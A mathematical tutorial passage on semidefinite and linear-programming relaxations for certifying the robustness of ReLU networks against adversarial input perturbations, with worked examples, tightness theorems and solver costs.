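Let $u$ be the sum inside a hidden unit and $z$ the unit's output. Then $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ exactly when

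$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge u, \qquad z(z - u) = 0 .$$

The equation allows only $z = 0$ and $z = u$, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two, so the three conditions encode the ReLU exactly. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) still starts from the same conditions.

The worst-case margin is now the maximum of $v^\top z$ over all $x$ in the box and all $z$ that satisfy these conditions. The objective is linear and no constraint contains a product of more than two variables, so we can lift the problem as before. We put $y = (1, x, z)$ and write $P[xz]$ for the entry of $P = yy^\top$ that holds the product $xz$, and $P[x]$ for the entry that holds $1 \cdot x$. Dropping the rank condition gives the ReLU relaxation:

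$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{P \succeq 0}\;\; & \textstyle\sum_j v_j P[z_j] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & P[z_j] \ge 0, \quad P[z_j] \ge \textstyle\sum_i W_{ji} P[x_i], \quad P[z_j^2] = \textstyle\sum_i W_{ji} P[x_i z_j], \\
& P[x_i^2] \le (l_i + h_i) P[x_i] - l_i h_i, \quad P[1] = 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of input $i$. Unlike the gradient relaxation, this program depends on the biases. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes them explicitly. A bias $b_j$ adds $b_j$ to the right side of the second inequality and $b_j P[z_j]$ to the right side of the equation.

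The matrix $P$ has as many rows as in the gradient relaxation.

### Why every input needs its own program

The last line of constraints encodes the input bounds $l_i \le x_i \le h_i$ by expanding $(x_i - l_i)(x_i - h_i) \le 0$. For inputs within $\epsilon$ of a given input $\bar x$ in each coordinate, the bounds are $l_i = \bar x_i - \epsilon$ and $h_i = \bar x_i + \epsilon$.

The corresponding constraints in the gradient relaxation, $P_{jj} \le 1$, limited the signs and slopes. These have the same ranges for every image, so one program per pair of classes was enough. The new constraints contain $\bar x$ and $\epsilon$. Rescaling the variables with $x = \bar x + \epsilon t$, as Dathathri and colleagues do, returns the box constraint to the form $P[t_i^2] \le 1$, but it moves $\bar x$ and $\epsilon$ into the ReLU constraints, because the sum in unit $j$ becomes $W_j \bar x + \epsilon W_j t$.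 Each image therefore needs nine programs, one per wrong class.

The quadratic constraints account for the starting value of each hidden sum, which determines how far the unit is from switching on or off. The gradient relaxation ignores this value.

### Vectors on a sphere

As before, any permitted $P$ is a table of inner products. Let $\vec e$ be the vector for the constant 1, which has length 1 because $P[1] = 1$. The entry $P[x]$ is the projection $\vec x \cdot \vec e$, and $P[x^2]$ is the squared length of $\vec x$. For real numbers, $P[x^2]$ would equal $P[x]^2$. In the relaxation, $\vec x$ may also have a component perpendicular to $\vec e$, so $P[x^2]$ can be larger than $P[x]^2$.

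The box constraint says that $\vec x$ lies in a ball centred at $\tfrac12(l + h)\vec e$ with radius $\tfrac12(h - l)$. (The paper prints the radius with the opposite sign.) The ReLU equation says that $\vec z$ is perpendicular to $\vec z - \vec u$. The vector $\vec z$ therefore lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to $\vec u$ as a diameter. As with the ball in Wang and colleagues' per-unit relaxation, the largest projection on $\vec e$ is

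$$\tfrac12\big(\vec u \cdot \vec e + \|\vec u\|\big).$$

If $\vec u$ has no perpendicular part, its length is $|\vec u \cdot \vec e|$ and the formula gives exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(\vec u \cdot \vec e)$. For a given projection, a longer $\vec u$ allows a higher output. All the excess in a single unit's output therefore comes from the perpendicular part, and any constraint that keeps $\|\vec u\|$ small tightens the relaxation.

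Take a unit with a single input of weight 1, so that $u$ is the input itself, and let it range from $-1$ to $3$. The ball for $\vec u$ has centre $\vec e$ and radius 2. At value 0, $\vec u$ is perpendicular to $\vec e$ and can be up to $\sqrt3$ long. The relaxation then allows an output of $\tfrac12\sqrt3 \approx 0.866$, while the true output is 0. For a general range $[l, h]$ and a value $a$ in it, the ceiling is

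$$\tfrac12\Big(a + \sqrt{(l + h)a - lh}\,\Big).$$

### The linear-programming relaxation

The linear-programming relaxation keeps $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge u$ but replaces the equation with a straight ceiling. If $u$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $h > 0$, the ceiling is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

$$z \le \frac{h\,(u - l)}{h - l} .$$

These three inequalities enclose the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. Salman, Yang and colleagues credit the formula to Ehlers (2017) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). For a unit whose input ranges from $-1$ to $3$, the linear upper bound at input 0 is $3 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.75$, which is lower than the semidefinite bound of 0.866.

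For any single unit that can switch, the linear program has a lower ceiling than the semidefinite program. The semidefinite ceiling is a concave function of $a$ that equals 0 at $a = l$ and $h$ at $a = h$, so it can't drop below the straight line between those two points, which is the linear program's ceiling. The linear program's triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over a given range.

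Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including Wong and Kolter's, can do no better than the program that uses the best such set for every unit. Solving that program exactly took them more than 22 CPU-years. It certified only slightly larger radii than Wong and Kolter's faster bound, and the smallest attack that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. They call this limit a barrier and say it doesn't apply to the ReLU relaxation, which doesn't relax each unit separately.

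### Two units that share their inputs

In the two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at the origin, the input $(\epsilon/2, \epsilon/2)$ gives true outputs $z_1 = \epsilon$ and $z_2 = 0$. For the same input, the linear program allows $z_1$ to be anything from $\epsilon$ to $1.5\epsilon$ and $z_2$ anything from 0 to $\epsilon$, in any combination.

The ReLU relaxation also allows $z_1$ to reach $1.5\epsilon$, but only if $z_2 = 0$. Reaching $1.5\epsilon$ requires the perpendicular parts of $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ to be equal, which makes $\vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ as long as possible and $\vec x_1 - \vec x_2$ zero. Likewise, $z_2$ can reach $0.866\epsilon$ only if $z_1 = \epsilon$. The largest sum is about $1.91\epsilon$, compared with $2.5\epsilon$ for the linear program.

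Over the whole box, the objective is at most

$$\tfrac12\big(2\,\vec x_1 \cdot \vec e + \|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\big) \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(2\epsilon + 2\sqrt2\,\epsilon\big) = (1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon .$$

The relaxation reaches this value with $\vec x_1 = \epsilon\vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ perpendicular to $\vec e$ with length $\epsilon$. This $\vec x_2$ doesn't correspond to any number, because it represents a value of 0 whose square is $\epsilon^2$. The linear program gives $3\epsilon$, so here the semidefinite program tightens the bound more by coupling the two units than it loosens it by treating each unit less tightly.

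A linear program can also give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation if it uses more information than the range of $u$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes the tightest convex relaxation of a single unit given the bounds on each of its inputs.

 In the two-unit example, the inequalities in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) include

$$z_1 \le \epsilon + x_2, \qquad z_2 \le \epsilon - x_2 ,$$

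which add up to the exact bound, $2\epsilon$. This doesn't make the approach better in general. For $|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|$, whose true maximum is also $2\epsilon$, the strengthened linear relaxation gives $4\epsilon$ and the ReLU relaxation $2.83\epsilon$.

The ReLU relaxation also omits some valid conditions. A unit's output $z$ and the difference $z - u$ are never negative, so all products of such quantities are nonnegative too. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, point out that the 2018 program doesn't require this. In the two-unit example, the optimal vectors give $(z_1 - u_1)(z_2 - u_2)$ a value of about $-0.21\epsilon^2$, so adding the condition would lower the bound. Brown and colleagues compared the 2018 relaxation with their stronger program on 100 random networks with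 two inputs and ten hidden units. Their program was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the 2018 relaxation, which was never exact.

### Never looser than the gradient relaxation

The gradient relaxation also gives $(1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon$ for the two-unit example. A short calculation shows that the ReLU relaxation is at least as tight as the gradient relaxation for every one-hidden-layer network at every input.

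Write each input vector as $\vec x_i = \bar x_i \vec e + \epsilon p_i$, where $p_i$ has length at most 1. The vector for the sum in unit $j$ is then $\bar u_j \vec e + \epsilon g_j$, where $\bar u_j$ is the sum at the given input and $g_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\, p_i$. The output of the unit can rise by at most

$$\tfrac12\big(\bar u_j + \epsilon\, g_j \cdot \vec e + \|\bar u_j \vec e + \epsilon g_j\|\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar u_j) \;\le\; \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\big(g_j \cdot \vec e + \|g_j\|\big),$$

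by the triangle inequality and the identity $\tfrac12(\bar u_j + |\bar u_j|) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar u_j)$. For a positive output weight, the right side is what the unit contributes to the gradient relaxation. For a negative weight, what matters is how far the output can fall. The constraints $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge u$ limit the fall to $\max(0, -\epsilon\, g_j \cdot \vec e)$, which is at most $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(\|g_j\| - g_j \cdot \vec e)$, again the contribution to the gradient relaxation.

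The two bounds are equal if every $\bar u_j$ is zero and no output weight is negative, as in the two-unit example at the origin. The table gives bounds on the rise in output for this example and for the earlier one-input networks.

| Network and input | True rise | Gradient relaxation | Linear program | ReLU relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ at 0, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
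| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ at 0 | $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at 0, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Two-unit example at $(0, 0)$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ |
| Two-unit example at $(2\epsilon, 0)$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2.162\epsilon$ |
| Two-unit example at $(-2\epsilon, 0)$ | 0 | $2.414\epsilon$ | 0 | $0.5\epsilon$ |

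The ReLU relaxation is loose in three rows where the linear program is exact. No unit switches in these rows, but the semidefinite constraints alone don't enforce $z = u$ or $z = 0$. Computing the range of each sum first and substituting $u$ or 0 for every unit that can't switch makes the relaxation exact in all three rows.

Another remedy is to add the linear ceilings to the semidefinite program, as Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues do in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. The combined program is at least as tight as either part alone, but the ceilings don't always help. In the two-unit example at the origin, the semidefinite optimum has $z_1 = z_2 = 1.207\epsilon$ at the input $(\epsilon, 0)$, where the linear ceilings are $1.5\epsilon$, so the bound stays at $2.414\epsilon$.

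### Random weights

The advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the network, at least for random weights. Raghunathan and colleagues consider $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, with every entry of $W$ drawn at random from $-1$ and $1$, all output weights equal to 1, $\bar x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$. They prove that the linear program's bound is always at least $\tfrac12 md$, while the ReLU relaxation's bound is at most a constant times

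$$m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d + m)}$. If $m = d$, the ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

The linear program's bound is at least $\tfrac12 md$, because one feasible point attains that value. Every hidden sum ranges from $-d$ to $d$, so at $x = 0$ the linear relaxation allows each ReLU output to be as large as $d/2$, and all $m$ units can reach this limit at once.

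They show that the semidefinite ReLU relaxation's bound, like the gradient relaxation's, never exceeds the spectral bound, which here is $\sqrt{md}\,\|W\|_2$, because the sphere constraint implies $\|\vec z_j\| \le \|\vec u_j\|$. The spectral norm of a random sign matrix is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$, so the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $\sqrt{md}\,(\sqrt m + \sqrt d)$. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the linear program's bound is at least 196,000. The spectral norm is typically about $\sqrt{500} + \sqrt{784} \approx 50$, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 31,500.

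The result also holds for the gradient relaxation, which has the same value in this setting. When all output weights are positive, letting the slopes vary freely does not increase the true maximum at the origin, so by Grothendieck's inequality both semidefinite bounds are at most 78% above the true maximum. The linear program's bound can exceed it by any factor if the network is large enough.

Random signs favor the semidefinite programs, however, because every unit can switch and the weights of different units are nearly unrelated, so no input can bring all the sums near their upper limits at once. Training can produce networks where few units switch, and for those the linear program's bound is much less loose.

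### The test on digit images

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the certificates on three MNIST networks at $\epsilon = 0.1$, using the same 1,000 random test images for each. Two networks had one hidden layer of 500 units, one trained on the gradient relaxation and the other on Wong and Kolter's linear program. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained adversarially with PGD at $\epsilon = 0.3$. None was trained on the ReLU relaxation. The table gives the error under PGD and the share of images that each method failed to certify.

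| | Trained on gradient relaxation | Trained on linear program | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Uncertified, ReLU relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Uncertified, linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Uncertified, gradient relaxation | 35% | 93% | – |

The ReLU relaxation certified about 80% of the images on all three networks. On the network trained on the linear program, it certified slightly more images than the linear program did. The linear program certified no images on the adversarially trained network, which is the most important case because its training did not encourage any relaxation to be tight.

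On the adversarially trained network, 9% of the images remained undecided, and a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. After the PGD attack, the correct class led the closest wrong class by an average of 4.5 on certified images, but by only 1.2 on uncertified ones.

In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues retested the three networks on 500 images, with a faster solver and tighter ranges for the hidden units. They certified 85.2%, 80.2% and 91.0% of the images, all within 2.4 percentage points of the accuracy under PGD. They credit the tighter ranges for the improvement. That is plausible for the adversarially trained network, whose certified share rose from 82% to 91%. With one hidden layer, though, interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of every hidden sum, so the rise from 80% to 85.2% on the network trained on the gradient relaxation needs another explanation. The different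 sample of images may account for part of it.

In the 2018 test, a semidefinite program took about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor, and a linear program about five.

### Repeating the constraints layer by layer

Like the per-unit relaxation of Wang and colleagues, the ReLU relaxation extends to deeper networks. Every unit in layer $k$ gets the same three conditions, with its sum computed from the previous layer's outputs $x^{(k-1)}$. For the adversarially trained network, $P$ has $1 + 784 + 200 + 100 + 50 = 1{,}135$ rows.

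The inputs of the first layer have known limits, but those of the later layers don't, so Raghunathan and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. Applying the ReLU to the limits of a sum gives the range of the unit's output. (The printed formula omits this last step. A unit that is always off could then get a negative upper limit, which its output of 0 would violate.) Each hidden output that feeds another layer then gets a constraint of the same form as the input box:

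$$P[z^2] \le (l + h)\,P[z] - l h .$$

Without these constraints, the program would still be valid and have a finite optimum, since no $\vec z$ is longer than its $\vec u$. But the length of $\vec z$ affects the next layer just as the length of $\vec x$ affects the first, and the sphere constraint alone allows $\vec z$ to be long even when its projection is small.

A network with one input shows the effect:

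$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.8\big), \qquad \bar x = 0,\;\; \epsilon = 1 .$$

The true maximum is $0.2$, at $x = 1$. Let $z$ be the output of the inner ReLU. Without a constraint on the range of $z$, $\vec z$ can be any vector of length at most 1 with a nonnegative projection on $\vec e$, and the relaxation gives $0.3125$, at $P[z] = 0.625$. Interval arithmetic shows that $z$ lies between 0 and 1, so the constraint $P[z^2] \le P[z]$ is valid. Adding it lowers the bound to about $0.208$.

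On the adversarially trained digit network, leaving out the intermediate constraints raised the uncertified share from 18% to more than 90%. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe tight intermediate bounds as critical for semidefinite relaxations of deep networks.

Ueda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On digit networks with 20 units per layer, removing the intermediate constraints changed the optimal value only slightly and made the programs easier to solve. With ten layers, their solver solved 14% of the original programs and all of the programs without the constraints. They argue that researchers adopted the constraints from linear programming, which needs them to form its triangles, even though the semidefinite encoding of a ReLU is complete without any range.

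The two findings are compatible. Ueda and colleagues could compare optimal values only on programs that every method solved, which excluded most of the deepest networks, and they measured the change in the bound rather than the share of images certified. Their layers were also much narrower than the 2018 network's. The constraints probably matter more in wide layers, where the excess lengths of hundreds of vectors can add up in the next layer's sums.

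## When the ReLU relaxation is exact, and what it costs to solve

A solution of the ReLU relaxation consists of a vector $\vec e$ for the constant 1, one vector for each input, and one for each hidden unit. If all these vectors lie on one line, each is a multiple of $\vec e$, and the multipliers satisfy the original ReLU conditions. The matrix $P$ then has rank one, and the bound equals the network's output at an actual input.

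Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, also requires this rank-one solution to be the only one. We then call the relaxation exact, which is stronger than tight. For $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ at $x = 0$, the relaxation gives $\epsilon$, the true maximum, so it is tight. But every vector $\vec x$ of length $\epsilon$ reaches this value. Interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they return neither of the actual worst-case inputs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$.

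### The nearest input with a chosen hidden output

Zhang's theorem is about a different problem from the worst-case margin. We choose a target $\hat z$ for the outputs of the hidden layer and look for the input nearest to $\bar x$, in Euclidean distance, that comes within $\rho$ of the target:

$$\min_x \|x - \bar x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \hat z\|_2 \le \rho .$$

The relaxation of a minimum gives a lower bound. If the relaxation is exact, it also gives the nearest input.

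With a single unit, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the geometry is simple enough to solve completely. The relaxation confines $\vec z$ to the ball that has the segment from the origin to $\vec x$ as a diameter, with centre $\vec x/2$. (Zhang writes the ReLU equation as $z(z - x) \le 0$, which fills in the sphere.) Suppose $\hat z > \rho$ and $\bar x$ lies below the target. The ball comes within $\rho$ of the target if

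$$\|\hat z\,\vec e - \vec x/2\| - \|\vec x/2\| \le \rho .$$

The points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a branch of a hyperbola. The correct answer is its tip, which lies on the line through $\vec e$ at $x = \hat z - \rho$. If $\bar x$ is close to the tip, the tip is the nearest point of the curve and the relaxation is exact. If $\bar x$ is further away, a point on the side of the curve is nearer.

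For $\hat z = 1$ and $\bar x = -2$, the relaxation is exact for $\rho$ below $\tfrac13$ and loose from there up to 1. At $\rho = \tfrac12$, the nearest input whose output is within $\rho$ of $\hat z$ is $0.5$, which is $2.5$ away from $\bar x$, but the relaxation gives a distance of $\sqrt6 \approx 2.449$. Once $\rho$ reaches 1, an output of 0 is within $\rho$ of $\hat z$, so the nearest such input is $\bar x$ itself and the relaxation is exact again.

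For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if the hidden output at $\bar x$ is already within $\rho$ of the target, or if

$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \quad \text{and} \quad \|W\bar x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|_2^2\, \big\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\big\|_\infty .$$

Here $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value of its entries, and the infinity norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

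These conditions are restrictive. The inverse exists only if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs. The limit on $\rho$ also keeps every output in the target ball above zero, so every hidden unit is active there and the ReLUs act as the identity. If one knew this in advance, finding the nearest input would be a convex problem. The theorem shows that the relaxation gives the right answer without this information.

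The two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin, satisfies the conditions. It has $WW^\top = 2I$, which gives $\kappa = 1$. For the target $(1, 1)$, the theorem guarantees exactness for every $\rho$ below $\tfrac14$. The nearest input is $(1 - \rho/\sqrt2,\; 0)$.

On the same network, the ReLU relaxation gives $2.414\epsilon$ for the maximum over the input box, where the truth is $2\epsilon$. There is no contradiction, because the theorem measures distance by Euclidean length and fixes a target for the hidden outputs. In this example, the change of distance alone makes the relaxation exact. As before, the objective is at most

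$$\tfrac12\big(2\,\vec x_1 \cdot \vec e + \|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\big).$$

The box limits the length of each vector to $\epsilon$ separately, whereas a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ requires $\|\vec x_1\|^2 + \|\vec x_2\|^2 \le \epsilon^2$. Under the ball constraint, the last two lengths sum to at most $2\epsilon$, and the bound is $2\epsilon$, which only $\vec x_1 = \epsilon\vec e$ and $\vec x_2 = 0$ attain.

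Zhang tested the theory on digit-recognition networks, using the hidden output for one image as the target and another image as the starting point. On a convolutional network, the relaxation had a rank-one solution in every test with the first layer alone and in none with two or more layers. That first layer has more units than the image has pixels, so $WW^\top$ has no inverse and the theorem doesn't apply. The relaxation can evidently be exact in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

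The failure with more layers occurs even in simple networks. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but its relaxation is looser. The one-layer relaxation requires $\vec z$ to lie in a ball around the target, while the two-layer relaxation only requires the first layer's vector to lie beyond a hyperbola, which leaves more room to the side.

These results don't make the relaxation exact for certification. An attack succeeds at any hidden output with a positive margin, and those outputs fill a half-space, not a ball. Zhang treats the half-space as the limit of ever larger balls and finds that the relaxation is generally loose for it. An exact solution for a ball inside the half-space can still be useful to an attacker because it gives a working adversarial example. It doesn't certify robustness, since an adversarial example nearer to the original input may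 lie outside the ball.

### Single units over a box

For an input box, even one hidden unit can make the ReLU relaxation loose. Suppose the unit's sum $a$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $h > 0$. The relaxation's upper bound on the unit's output is $\tfrac12\big(a + \sqrt{(l+h)a - lh}\,\big)$, which is concave in $a$ and equals the true output at $a = h$. The bound is largest at $a = h$ if and only if its slope there is nonnegative, which means $|l| \le 3h$. The relaxation is therefore loose when $|l| > 3h$.

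The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$ at $x = 0$ with $\epsilon = 3$ violates this condition because $x - 2$ ranges from $-5$ to $1$. The network's true maximum output is $1$, but the relaxation gives $1.125$.

A higher-order relaxation removes this error. The dual of the ReLU relaxation proves a bound by multiplying each constraint by a number and adding a square. At order 2, the multipliers may themselves be squares of linear expressions. For a unit whose sum $u$ never exceeds 1,

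$$1 - z = (1-z)^2 + z\,(1-z)^2 + (1-u)\,z^2 - z \cdot z(z-u) .$$

Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. The first three terms cannot be negative, because $z \ge 0$ and $u \le 1$, and the last is zero for a ReLU. So $z \le 1$, however low the sum can be.

The computation needed to find such certificates grows quickly. The order-2 matrix has a row for every product of up to two variables. For the digit network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, that is 826,255 rows, whereas the ReLU relaxation's matrix has 1,285.

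Azuma and colleagues had previously shown that, under further conditions, a related semidefinite relaxation called DeepSDP is tight for one hidden layer when there is a single hidden unit, when the input set is an ellipsoid, or when the input set is a box and the weight matrix is diagonal. A diagonal matrix gives each hidden unit its own input, so the problem splits into one-unit problems. In the two-unit example, both inputs feed both units, so the problem doesn't split.

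### Units that share inputs in pairs

In July 2026, Azuma and colleagues extended these results to units that share inputs in pairs. They first remove every unit that can't switch. The remaining units are the vertices of the input-sharing graph, and an edge connects two units if both have a nonzero weight on the same input. Their theorem requires this graph to be a matching, meaning each unit shares inputs with at most one other.

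The shared rank of a connected pair is the number of linearly independent vectors among the two units' weight vectors, restricted to the inputs they share. The theorem requires a shared rank of 1 for every pair, which means the shared inputs affect both units through a single number. Each unit's private inputs, those it doesn't share, must also be able to make its sum positive or negative whatever the shared inputs are. If the objective contains the inputs directly, as it does when some units are always active, it must not depend on a pair's inputs except through the same weighted sums.

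By the theorem, an order-2 relaxation is tight if both these conditions and the earlier ones for units that share no inputs hold. It builds one certificate for each pair or single unit, which avoids the very large matrix for the whole network.

Azuma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and four hidden units. One pair of units has the sums $\tfrac12 x_1 + x_2$ and $-\tfrac12 x_1 + x_3$, which share only $x_1$. Since $x_2$ and $x_3$ can shift their sums by up to 1 in either direction and $x_1$ by only $\tfrac12$, each sum can be positive or negative whatever the value of $x_1$. The network's true maximum is $6.5$. The solver MOSEK found an order-2 certificate for the pair, with an error of about $10^{-8}$ in its coefficients.

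The two-unit example satisfies the matching condition because its graph is a single edge. But the weights on the shared inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are not multiples of each other, so the shared rank is 2. Azuma and colleagues leave that case open. The units also have no private inputs. All inputs are shared in a fully connected network, so the theorem doesn't cover fully connected networks with two or more switching units, such as the digit networks from 2018.

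No certificate of this kind, at order 2 or higher, proves the exact bound for the two-unit example. Set $\epsilon = 1$ and suppose that $2 - z_1 - z_2$ equals a sum of squares, constraints times squares, and multiples of the ReLU equations. At every input $(1, x_2)$ in the box, $z_1 = 1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = 1 - x_2$, so $2 - z_1 - z_2$ is zero and every term in the sum must be zero too. The multiplier of the constraint $z_1 \ge 0$ is therefore zero along this segment, because $z_1$ is positive everywhere except at the end $x_2 = -1$.

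At that end, $z_1$ and its sum $u_1$ are both zero. If we raise $z_1$ alone, the left side falls at rate 1. On the right, only the constraint $z_1 - u_1 \ge 0$ contributes to the rate of change, and its multiplier is nonnegative, so the right side cannot fall at that rate. So no such certificate exists, although higher orders can give bounds as close to 2 as we like.

The same argument works for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - \tfrac12 x_2)$, applied at $x_2 = -2$. That point is outside the box, but polynomial identities hold everywhere. This network meets all the conditions listed above, so the theorem seems to need a further one. Both networks reach their maximum on a whole segment of inputs, whereas the pair in Azuma and colleagues' illustration reaches its maximum at a single input.

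### Why general solvers slow down

Even the original ReLU relaxation is slow to solve. At 25 minutes per program, certifying all 10,000 test images would take more than four years on one machine.

A general interior-point solver stores the whole matrix and at every step solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per constraint. In the worst case, a matrix with $n$ rows has about $n^2$ constraints and the number of operations grows like $n^6$, so doubling $n$ multiplies the time by 64. The ReLU relaxation has far fewer constraints, but its matrix still has a row for every input and every hidden unit. A digit classifier in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) has only 200 hidden units but needs a 986 by 986 matrix, which is already close to the limit of what the interior-point solver MOSEK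 can handle.

### Storing fewer columns

Chiu and Zhang replace $P$ with $UU^\top$, where $U$ has as many rows as $P$ but only $r$ columns. The product $UU^\top$ is always positive semidefinite. With $r = 10$, the 986-row example has fewer than 10,000 variables instead of about half a million. The replacement does not change the optimal value if the relaxation has an optimal solution of rank at most $r$. In the two-unit example, all the optimal vectors lie in a plane, so two columns are enough.

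The factored problem is no longer convex, so a local search may stop below the relaxation's maximum, and that value would not be a valid certificate. Chiu and Zhang therefore use the multipliers from the search in the dual, where any multipliers give a valid bound after an eigenvalue correction. They prove that, at a local optimum that satisfies a mild regularity condition, the multipliers either certify that the optimum is global or provide a direction in which to continue the search with an extra column. The condition can fail if the search gets stuck at the kink of a ReLU.

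Limiting the rank to $r$ makes the relaxation tighter, and with $r = 1$ it is the original problem. But the dual is the same for every $r$, so the certificates it gives can't be better than those from the full semidefinite program.

On an adversarially trained network, the low-rank method certified 76.2% of the images against attacks of bounded Euclidean length. Under PGD attack, 77.4% were still classified correctly, so at most 1.2% remained undecided. Linear programming certified 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that splits the problem into cases, certified 67.2% within its time limit. The low-rank method took about as long as the best linear relaxation, which is slow to solve exactly. It works for any number of hidden layers, including one. Chiu and Zhang extend it to the input box in an appendix, but these figures are for Euclidean attacks.

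### When the feasible set has no interior

An interior-point solver can fail at any program size if there is no matrix that has only positive eigenvalues and satisfies every inequality strictly. Ueda and colleagues found that such a matrix often doesn't exist for deep networks, a problem they call interior-point vanishing. Their semidefinite programs restrict the input to a box.

The range constraints on intermediate layers can force $P$ to have a zero eigenvalue. If a unit is off for every input in the box, its output has lower and upper bounds of 0, and the constraint becomes $P[z^2] \le 0$. The vector $\vec z$ must then be zero, which makes $P$ singular. This fits the finding that the semidefinite programs for deep networks became solvable without these constraints.

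The problem doesn't arise with one hidden layer in the ReLU relaxation as Raghunathan and colleagues wrote it, because only the inputs have range constraints. For any $\epsilon > 0$, we can tilt each input vector slightly in a different direction. If every hidden unit has at least one nonzero weight, each unit's $\vec u$ is no longer parallel to $\vec e$, and its sphere contains points that satisfy $z > 0$ and $z > u$. We can also tilt the vectors $\vec z$ so that all the vectors are linearly independent and $P$ has only positive eigenvalues.

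### Putting the semidefinite bound into a faster method

Bound propagation avoids solving a large program by replacing each layer's ReLUs with linear bounds and passing these back through the layers to the input. Chiu and colleagues report that such methods can handle millions of units, while semidefinite solvers become impractical above about 10,000. The linear bounds usually hold for a whole box of hidden sums, which makes them looser than necessary if the inputs form a Euclidean ball. The corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

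*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds an ellipsoid to this box and uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that only have to hold where the two overlap. The two-unit example shows what this gains. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \tfrac12(u + |u|)$, its output is

$$x_1 + \tfrac12\big(|u_1| + |u_2|\big), \qquad u_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad u_2 = x_1 - x_2 .$$

If the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, each sum ranges from $-\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ to $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. Using these two ranges separately gives a bound of $\epsilon + \sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 2.414\epsilon$. But the point $(u_1, u_2)$ also lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, where $|u_1| + |u_2|$ is at most $2\epsilon$. This lowers the bound to $2\epsilon$, which is the true maximum.

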